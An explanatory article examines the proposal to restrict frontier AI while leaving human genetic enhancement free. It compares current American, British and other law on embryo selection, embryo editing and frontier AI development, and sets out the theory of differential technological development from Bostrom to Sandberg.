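# Restricting artificial intelligence while leaving human genetic enhancement free

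## The proposal and the two technologies it compares

Some people who follow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to halt or tightly control its most advanced forms, but to leave parents and scientists largely free to use genetics to make future people more capable, above all more intelligent. They usually defend this combination by appealing to differential technological development, the idea that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective or beneficial ones.

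The proposal makes two claims, that advanced AI should be restricted and that human genetic enhancement should be left free, and a reader can accept either without the other. For example, a person who thinks AI could kill everybody may still think that no parent should pick a child's intelligence. The case for restricting AI depends on how much damage it could do and whether a restriction would hold, while the case for leaving enhancement free depends on what the procedures do to the child and how far parents may decide for someone who does not yet exist.

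Some defenders link the two claims. *New cause area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), calls a pause or slowdown of AI "the top priority". But a pause has to be followed by a solution, and the essay's author, who also publishes through a group called the Berkeley Genomics Project, thinks more intelligent people would be more likely to find one. On this view, enhancement would help address AI as well as benefit families. One claim could still hold without the other, since enhancement might be worth permitting even if it did nothing about AI.

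### Superintelligence and existential risk

These writers worry most about superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including research, planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if few people died, while a war that killed hundreds of millions would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

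Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use this difference of scale to explain why they treat AI as an exception. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they say they champion nuclear energy, human intelligence augmentation and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders, citing the coal that industrialised London. But they object to gambling with the whole species, particularly in a field they regard as immature.

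### Four possible positions

If each technology is either restricted or left free, there are four positions.

- **Restrict AI only.** *New cause area* takes this view, and Yudkowsky and Soares come close to it, although championing intelligence augmentation is not the same as asking governments to leave it alone.
- **Restrict enhancement only.** United States federal law comes nearest, since Congress, as NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* explains, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from even considering experiments with gene-edited human embryos, and it has passed no comparable ban on building advanced AI.
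- **Restrict both.** The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in his 2003 book *Enough* for holding back from human genetic engineering and from advanced robotics too.
- **Restrict neither.** The philosopher Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, proposed a "proactionary principle" that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit a new technology.

Many people can argue about human genetic enhancement without taking a position on AI. Madsen Pirie, in the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, would leave the choice of traits to parents. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* attacks the firms that want to edit embryos. Neither argument depends on a view of AI, so these texts alone are not enough to place either author in one of the four boxes.

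### Selection, editing and gene therapy

Genetic enhancement means choosing or changing genes to raise a trait above what the person would otherwise have had, rather than to prevent disease. Two of the methods start with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, or about 96,000 children. According to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, a clinician typically collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. After five or six days, a few of the embryos reach the blastocyst stage, and the parents can then have one implanted or frozen for later.

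In embryo selection, a laboratory tests the DNA of each embryo, and the parents decide which to implant partly on the results. Older tests screen for abnormal chromosomes or a specific inherited condition. Newer ones add polygenic scores, which predict traits by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, sells such predictions for height, hair colour and IQ as well as for disease. A doctor who offers its test stressed to CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, that screening does not alter the embryo's genes. Parents can therefore only select the best of what their own embryos contain.

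Embryo editing changes the DNA itself. The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts or rewrites it. In one approach, a scientist injects it into the egg together with the sperm so that the change reaches every cell of the developing body. Those include the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a child born from the embryo can pass the change to descendants. Editing could in principle give a child a variant that neither parent carries, which selection cannot do. The scientists who edited early human embryos at Columbia University in 2026 called clinical use "premature", Scientific American reported.

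Gene therapy treats a patient who has already been born. It targets somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so an error would probably not pass to the patient's children. The FDA approved the first CRISPR-based therapy, the sickle cell treatment Casgevy, in 2023. Doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby boy, born in 2024 with a rare metabolic disorder, by changing a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. The main difficulty is delivering the editor to the right organ. Truthdig reports that treatment usually costs millions of dollars per patient, and that a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment.

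Advocates of embryo editing argue that injecting a single cell in a dish might avoid the difficulty of delivering edits to billions of cells in a body. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The estimate warrants caution because it comes from an interested party and no clinic offers the procedure.

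Whether any of the three methods counts as treatment or enhancement depends on the aim. Parents can use selection to avoid Tay-Sachs disease or to get the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and the founders of one embryo-editing company first wrote about editing the genes of adults to make them smarter. Some aims are hard to classify. The backers of Preventive's research have in mind "correcting harmful mutations or installing beneficial genes", according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. A gene that gave a child unusual protection against heart disease would have a preventive aim, but it would also leave the child better protected than most people.

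The two aims also differ in difficulty. Correcting sickle cell disease means changing one gene, as Pirie points out, while intelligence depends on thousands, each with a small effect. A safe way to fix a single mutation would therefore not by itself make people more intelligent.

### What "unregulated" can mean

The demand that governments leave enhancement "unregulated" can mean at least four things, and they have very different consequences for a clinic.

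With no rules at all, any clinic could offer any procedure to anyone without having to show that it works. Writers who defend enhancement generally do not ask for this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an invention is its customers' own business if it risks only their lives and they volunteer, understanding all the dangers. An adult who paid for experimental gene therapy might meet those conditions, but an embryo cannot volunteer or understand anything. In practice, the danger of an unregulated market comes more from differences between countries' laws than from anyone's principles. The law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser laws.

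If genetic enhancement were subject only to ordinary medical safety rules, regulators would assess embryo editing as they assess a drug, by whether it works and what harm it does, regardless of whether the parents wanted a healthy heart or a high IQ for their child. This would loosen the rules on embryo editing in the United States, where the FDA is not allowed to consider applications for it. But it could tighten control of embryo selection if regulators began to demand proof that the predictions are accurate.

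If human genetic enhancement were left free, the state would set no rules on which traits parents may choose, though it could still license clinics, require counselling or keep a register of births. *The principle of genomic liberty*, a proposal for public policy on embryo engineering, holds that "Parents have the right to freely choose the genomes of their children", but it allows several exceptions that a state could regulate without breaching the principle. The legal scholar John Robertson had earlier developed a similar theory of "procreative liberty", which Fox (2018) describes in *Privatizing procreative liberty in the shadow of eugenics*. Robertson held that people should be free to use reproductive technology to have a child with particular traits unless the state has very good reasons to stop them. That is a high standard, but a serious danger to the child could presumably meet it.

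Under an **active subsidy**, governments or charities would pay for the research, or for parents to use the technology. This differs from leaving people free to use it, and can conflict with that freedom, because whoever pays can attach conditions. One reader replied to *New cause area* by imagining a charity that offered free cognitive enhancement to parents who also accepted a "moral" upgrade for the child. *New cause area* supports more money for the science and cheap access for everyone, but opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them, which it regards as eugenics.

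The same opposition to eugenics explains why many in this circle avoid the word "enhancement". *New cause area* says the word assumes a shared idea of what a better person is, and instead uses "reprogenetics" for technology that lets parents make genetic choices on behalf of their future children. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues more formally that there are no good and bad traits for a society to settle on collectively, so the choice belongs with each set of parents. It is fair to ask whether many separate choices could add up to something like a collective verdict on which traits are good.

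Most defenders of enhancement want the state to set safety rules without judging what the enhancement is for, or at least not to veto particular traits. *New cause area* asks for technology that is "inexpensive, widespread, legal, functional, safe", and a technology is unlikely to be reliably safe if nobody is allowed to check it. The slogan "Restrict AI and leave enhancement unregulated" therefore overstates the policy they defend.

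### The people pressing for enhancement

The Berkeley Genomics Project is a nonprofit, unconnected with the University of California, that promotes safe, accessible and powerful human genetic engineering. From June 10 to 12, 2025, it held a conference called the Reproductive Frontiers Summit for around 100 people at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley. Lighthaven is a base for the rationalists, a community that grew up around the online forum LessWrong and is particularly interested in the risks of AI. This overlap partly explains why the same people so often support both restricting AI and leaving human genetic enhancement free.

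Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the project, said he wanted investors to talk to companies and scientists to talk to entrepreneurs. The interest went well beyond disease. In their invitation, *Attend the 2025 Reproductive Frontiers Summit*, the organisers looked forward to parents giving their children the genetic foundations for "long, healthy, sane, capable lives". The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, told the audience that future historians studying how humans took control of their own evolution would single out the meeting, Undark (2026) reported. The guest list drew criticism, and several participants said it included a pseudonymous blogger known for writing on race and intelligence. The organisers scheduled a second summit for June 16–18, 2026, with embryo editing and artificial wombs among the subjects.

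Four American companies set out to edit embryos, and two of them have closed. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was the most open about enhancement. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described the company's purpose as eliminating inherited disease or enhancing desirable traits, and its founders had written the essay on making adults smarter. The company may have planned trials in Honduras, beyond the reach of American rules. It closed in late 2025 because, according to its chief executive, Chase Denecke, it could not raise more money.

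The other three companies stated medical aims. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, broke up in a dispute between its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli. Undark, relying on a post by Tie, dates the closure to March 2026, but an earlier date looks more likely. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society says the company closed soon after it named its advisers in October 2025. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, says it had stopped work months before Tie founded her next company, Origin Genomics, in March.

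Origin, also in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells taken from embryos donated by affected families. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. She has called in the journal *Trends in Genetics* for public funding, but she rules out using editing to enhance traits such as intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million from investors who include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it aims to prevent disease and will not run human trials until it has established safety, as Business Standard (2025) reported.

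Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that these companies are really in the business of improving babies and are not honest about it. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Outsiders can't reliably tell from mission statements who is right, and a founder's motives do not constrain a later owner or a rival who adopts the method.

Nucleus already sells embryo selection by predicted IQ for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics around the world. It also funds research at Columbia on editing eggs, sperm and embryos, and hopes to eventually offer editing to customers.

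## What the law now permits for AI and for genetic enhancement

In the United States, Nucleus can legally sell parents a prediction of each embryo's IQ, but nobody can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Hunt reported for CNN, in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, that some 70 countries have laws against starting such a pregnancy. A company may train the most capable AI system it can afford if it meets certain testing, reporting and publication requirements. The law on embryo editing and frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) is therefore nearly the opposite of the proposal. Embryo selection is the exception, because American parents already have most of the freedom to select embryos that defenders of enhancement ask for.

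### How a budget clause blocks embryo editing in the United States

Congress has never made it a specific crime to create a genetically edited baby. It gets much the same result through the FDA's budget.

Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product in people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which requests an exemption from the ban on distributing unapproved products. The FDA treats an edited embryo meant for pregnancy as such a product. The trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects.

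Section 734 of the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, which funded the FDA for the 2026 budget year, bars FDA staff from spending the money to acknowledge an application for any trial that would deliberately give a human embryo "a heritable genetic modification". It also deems any such application "to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin and the exemption cannot take effect. An applicant who heard nothing might otherwise have claimed that the 30 days had run out and that the trial could go ahead. A clinic that went ahead anyway would be using an unapproved product without an exemption, which federal drug law already forbids.

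The clause does not distinguish between treatment and enhancement. It would block an application to prevent Tay-Sachs disease as well as one to raise a child's IQ, however good the safety data.

The provision also doesn't stop scientists from editing embryos in a laboratory. A scientist who edits an embryo in a dish and never implants it does not normally need an IND, so the work at Columbia and at Origin Genomics can go on. The Congressional Western Caucus, a group of House members, describes the provision too broadly when it says the provision prohibits the "editing" of heritable genes. Laboratory embryo editing relies heavily on private money because a separate budget clause, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, denies federal funds to research that creates or destroys human embryos.

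### Whether the clause is still in force

Because Section 734 applies only to "funds made available by this Act", Congress has to renew it whenever it renews the funding. When the 2026 budget year ended on September 30, 2026, Congress had not agreed on a full budget for the next one. It passed a stopgap that keeps the government funded at current levels through December 11, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline* (2026).

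The new stopgap very probably keeps the embryo clause in force. Stopgap laws usually carry over existing conditions along with funding, and the one Congress passed in 2025 continued spending "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's Acts. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists changes in the new stopgap on matters from hemp to fighting wildfires, but none on embryos.

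On June 4, 2026, the House passed a bill that would keep the clause for the whole of the 2027 budget year, under the same section number. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, an analysis on an FDA law blog, suggest that the provision may be a step towards tighter constraints. That seems doubtful, since the 2026 law already contained it.

The Senate is further behind. Its Appropriations Committee released its own text for the FDA's budget on November 10, but the full Senate had passed none of the twelve spending bills for 2027 when Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) appeared later that month. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and some want another short stopgap so they can settle the budget themselves. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), the talks have stalled, mainly over defence spending and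 the war in Iran, and embryo research does not appear among the disputes.

A future Congress could end the ban on embryo editing without a repeal vote by leaving the clause out of a budget. Companies would still have to persuade the FDA that a trial was safe enough to begin.

### Bans in other countries

Other countries have put their bans into permanent law, which makes them harder to remove. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allows a clinic to place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, which excludes any embryo with altered DNA. Anyone who implants an altered embryo faces up to ten years in prison.

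Parliament made one exception in 2015, allowing clinics to use mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and the procedure replaces the mother's faulty ones with a donor's. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the national fertility regulator, must approve each case. It also licenses laboratory research on embryos, including editing them, for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Hunt says the usual limit elsewhere is also 14 days.

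After the researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, China added "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies" to Article 336 of its criminal code, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

Japan followed much later. Its guidelines had told researchers not to implant edited embryos, but anyone who ignored them faced no penalty, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. On July 17, 2026, parliament passed a law with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

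Japan's ban on reproductive genome editing and the penalties for it take effect on July 24, 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a News-Medical report. The law does not restrict gene therapy for existing patients, and scientists may still edit embryos for basic research if government ministers supervise the work. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, welcomed the law but wrote in *Nature Medicine* that better safety data and changing ethical views could justify revisiting the ban.

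Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights, allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genomes of descendants. This rules out gene therapy to make a healthy adult more intelligent, even though the adult's children would not inherit the change. The treaty binds only the countries that have ratified it, and neither the United Kingdom nor Germany has signed it.

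South Africa's position is unclear. Its national guidelines on research ethics, revised in 2024, set out conditions for research on heritable editing, and some critics took this to mean that the country had become the first to permit it. But the National Health Act of 2003 forbids anyone to manipulate the genetic material of embryos for the purpose of reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether this also covers editing. Guidelines can't override an Act of Parliament, so a company that relied on them would take a serious legal risk.

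### Why the law treats embryo selection differently

The legal difference between selecting and editing embryos affects Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a New York couple interviewed by NPR. Nicole has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths that can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have had several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

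American law lets them test as many embryos as they can produce and implant any that are free of the mutation, but not have an affected embryo corrected and then implant it. They have donated three affected embryos to Origin Genomics for research, which is lawful because nobody will implant them.

A clinic that selects an embryo does not change its DNA, so under American rules the FDA has no new drug or biological product to approve. Section 734 does not apply either, because nobody has "created or modified" the embryo to include a genetic change.

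No federal law limits which traits American parents may test for, so a clinic can offer scores for IQ and height as freely as tests for cystic fibrosis. Many testing laboratories hold federal certification, but that certification covers whether they read DNA accurately, not whether a score predicts how a child will turn out. In 2024 the FDA tried to apply its medical device rules to tests that laboratories design for their own use, but a federal court struck down the attempt the following year.

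This leaves professional bodies, which can only advise. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer patients polygenic embryo screening, because nobody had shown it to be accurate, safe or useful. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had complained in 2024 that the practice was moving too fast for the evidence.

Herasight, a Silicon Valley firm, sells a test called NeuroRisk that scores embryos from 0 to 100 for rare mutations linked to autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability. It charges $25,000 for one batch of embryos, or $50,000 for several batches over five years, according to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of reporting by the New York Post. One of the company's statisticians and his wife had two viable embryos, which scored 88 and about 60, and chose the one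 with the lower score.

No regulator has to decide whether Herasight's NeuroRisk test works before the company sells it. Jonathan Anomaly, a co-founder of Herasight, says the medical societies are criticising the wrong kind of test, because NeuroRisk looks for rare damaging mutations and does not add up thousands of small genetic differences. He may be right that their statements do not fit his product exactly.

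Britain regulates selection much more tightly. The 1990 Act, as amended in 2008, allows clinics to test embryos only for certain purposes, including to find chromosomal faults that could prevent a live birth, genetic conditions that carry a significant risk of serious illness or disability, or a tissue match with a sick brother or sister. The HFEA decides which genetic conditions are serious enough. Parents may choose a child's sex only to avoid a serious condition that mainly affects one sex. Clinics may not test embryos to choose a taller or more intelligent child.

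In Britain, whether an embryo test is lawful depends on its purpose, while federal law in the United States applies only when somebody has changed the embryo's DNA. Leaving enhancement free would require little change to American law on embryo selection, but in Britain Parliament would have to rewrite the list of permitted purposes.

### What binds the developers of frontier AI

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a company to get a permit before training a more capable AI model, and neither limits how capable a model may be. Their rules mostly concern what the company has to assess, publish and report.

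The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

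These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the powers in these laws, the power to withdraw a model comes closest to what advocates of restriction want, but the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. A developer that built a dangerous system elsewhere and kept it for its own use would largely escape the Act. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a system could do its damage before anyone offered it for sale.

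California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does cover some internal use of AI. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally.

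Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The Act also protects whistleblowers. A large developer that breaks its published plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and not legally binding.

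Under these rules, a company can train a larger AI model without first proving it safe, unless another law prohibits it, whereas an American company cannot implant an edited embryo even with excellent evidence of safety. The rules could still help a government that later wanted to restrict AI, because it would already know which companies were training the largest models and what had gone wrong with those models.

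The table shows how the main activities stood at the end of 2026.

| Activity | United States | United Kingdom | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Banned in effect, through the FDA's budget | Banned, with up to ten years in prison | Banned in China; criminal penalties in Japan from July 2027; disputed in South Africa |
| Editing embryos in a laboratory without implanting them | Mostly free under federal law, but without federal money | Licensed, for up to 14 days | Allowed in Japan under ministerial supervision |
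| Selecting embryos to avoid a serious inherited disease | Free | Licensed, for conditions the HFEA has approved | Varies by country |
| Selecting embryos for predicted IQ or height | Free | Banned | Varies by country |
| Training a more capable AI model | Free federally; large developers report some risks in California | Free | Reported in the EU above 10²⁵ operations, if meant for its market |
| Releasing a frontier AI model | Free federally; published safety information and incident reports in California | Free of any special licence | Tested and reported in the EU, where the Commission can order its withdrawal |

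## Differential technological development and its criteria for choosing what to slow

Legislators wrote most of these rules for one technology at a time, whereas differential technological development compares technologies to influence the order in which they arrive. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, may have been the first to try it. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours, and developed and taught ways to defend besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

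### Bostrom's 2002 definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably could not be stopped, because the world has many independent powers and no ban is completely effective. But he thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies.

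His main example was nanotechnology, particularly microscopic robots that could copy themselves and eat the biosphere. He expected such robots to be easier to build than a defence against them, so he wanted the defence in place before many independent powers could build the robots. In biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and slower work on biological weapons.

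Bostrom then named some technologies that seemed especially worth promoting because they could reduce many risks at once: superintelligence, intelligence augmentation, information technology, and surveillance.

In the same paper, he roughly ranked a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely way for humanity to go extinct suddenly, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. But he reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that having it early would help with the other risks. For example, it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive robots and an adequate defence. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

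People who now want to restrict AI and leave enhancement free therefore agree with Bostrom's 2002 list about making humans more intelligent and disagree with it about AI. The agreement is fairly loose, since "intelligence augmentation" covers any method and Bostrom did not single out genetics. He also conceded in a note that augmentation would make evil people more intelligent too, and so better at pursuing their ambitions.

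In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as part of the strategy. He wonders whether people classify technologies by the danger they hear about most, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. If he is right, today's classifications might look as odd in twenty years as those from 2002 do now.

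### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom has also suggested that people will eventually obtain every important capability that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific effort more or less stops. Sandberg calls this the technology completion conjecture. If it is true, a ban can only delay a technology, but the order in which technologies arrive could still make an enormous difference. Sandberg points out that nothing forced people to start long sea voyages before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the New World. If engineers had built space rockets before physicists discovered radioactivity, some people might have been living away from Earth by the time a nuclear war became possible.

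In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as a society remains in a vulnerable condition, so the total risk grows with time. At a hypothetical 0.1% chance per year, the risk of a deadly asteroid impact would be about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. It depends mainly on how well people have prepared, much as the danger of crossing a minefield depends more on having a map than on walking quickly.

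The arrival of superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so delay can reduce it if people use the time to make AI safer. But delay also prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might end. Sandberg describes an argument on these grounds for a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, and says that people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the argument is correct.

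In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large, expensive plants. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household ingredients, civilisation might well have ended soon after people learned how.

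Bostrom's definition now centred on existential risk. He argued that societies should slow harmful technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and speed up those that reduce such risks, whether from nature or from other technologies. He did not think this would be enough by itself, and also considered much more drastic measures, including very extensive surveillance.

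Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on speeding things up. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* called for "defensive acceleration", or advancing technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better computer security and protection against pandemics. He preferred defences that do not require people to trust a central authority. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a later online post that builds on Bostrom and Buterin, considers technologies that would work only when used for defence.

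### The kinds of technology that reduce risk

Jonas Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg (2022) developed the idea further in *Differential technology development*. They thought that earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape individual technologies. They wanted governments, charities and companies to consider all the technologies under development together and make use of the ways some reduce the risks of others.

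In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define a risk-increasing technology as one that harms society insidiously or could cause a catastrophe. Three kinds of technology can reduce the risk.

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.
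- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would protect people even if a laboratory engineered a worse member of that family.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk, as when manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technology because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, but they could also be called safety technology because they are built into the car.

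Alignment methods, which make an AI system reliably pursue its makers' aims, are safety technologies. Genetic enhancement is harder to classify. It might be a substitute for advanced AI if more intelligent people could do some of the research that others want AI to do, or it might help indirectly if those people found better alignment methods.

Sandbrink and colleagues have become more modest about what the framework can do. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented it as a "responsible innovation principle". A December 2023 revision described it as "one lens" for generating options that governments could then consider more fully. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), replaces Bostrom's term with the phrase in its title but keeps the three kinds of risk-reducing technology. On the later view, showing that a technology increases risk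 gives a government a reason to consider slowing it, but does not settle whether it should.

### How the framework applies to low-emission energy

The group's main example is limiting climate change. A coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology whose harm builds up gradually. Carbon capture is a safety technology, because it modifies the station to release less carbon dioxide. A sea wall would be a defensive technology, since it protects a town from rising water without changing the station. Solar panels are a substitute, because they produce electricity without burning coal.

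Solar power was initially much too expensive to compete. People supported it first because fossil fuels would one day run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. Their persistence worked because manufacturers got better at making panels as they made more of them. Sandberg cites "Swanson's law", according to which the price of a solar module falls by 20% every time the total number ever shipped doubles.

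After *n* doublings, the price is therefore 0.8ⁿ of its starting level. Three doublings, or eight times the original total, bring it down to about 51%, and ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the original total, to about 11%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which leads to the next doubling. A government that subsidises early panels therefore gets some clean electricity and also makes solar power cheaper than coal sooner, even if it never bans coal.

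The example also shows that the approach can help when a harmful technology is already widespread, a point made in the 2022 preprint. Coal had powered whole economies for generations before solar power became cheap.

Climate change is a relatively favourable case for substitution, however. Its damage accumulates over decades, so a substitute that arrives late still prevents some of it, whereas a substitute for a technology that could kill everybody would have to arrive before the first disaster. Electricity buyers also care little how their power is generated, while it is less obvious what could replace a superintelligence for those who want one.

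### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

Differential technological development can work only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

People have sometimes badly misjudged what a technology would lead to. When somebody asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, officials told the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

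Sandberg thinks prediction is easier in three situations. In the first, the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. In the second, the technology improves smoothly, so people can project its effects. The falling cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping one's genome private will eventually be almost impossible. In the third, the technology spreads slowly enough for people to see what goes wrong, as happened with cars.

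The best-known cases of governments speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg estimates that they brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more each, but regards them as bad examples because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable part of its budget on them. Money probably goes further in a neglected field, where early research tends to produce large gains.

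Encryption meets both conditions unusually well. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all encryption now in use. Researchers know this, so they can design new encryption before anyone builds such a machine. The National Security Agency and Google are among those working on replacements.

It is generally easier to speed up a protective technology than to stop a dangerous one, because stopping requires everybody to hold back. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that this is a good idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. But the same arithmetic helps a good project that needs only one funder. Even if each of 20 funders had a 95% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would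 still be about a 64% chance that one of them paid for it. (The numbers are invented.)

For this reason, and because researchers object more to funding cuts than to new grants, Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing dangerous ones. The proposal to restrict AI depends on slowing a technology, which he considers harder. A government that regarded enhancement as a protective technology would presumably want to fund it as well as leave it unrestricted.

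Sandberg also expects the strategy to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem. Genetic enhancement would help only very indirectly, because the enhanced children would have to grow up and then choose to work on AI.

### The criteria for slowing a technology

None of these writers gives a complete list of what should count in favour of slowing a technology, but their work suggests eight criteria.

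1. *The size of the worst harm.* Bostrom measures a risk by how many people it affects, how badly it affects each of them and how probable it is. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can get over, and a recession is a local one. Existential risks are at the extreme on the first two counts.

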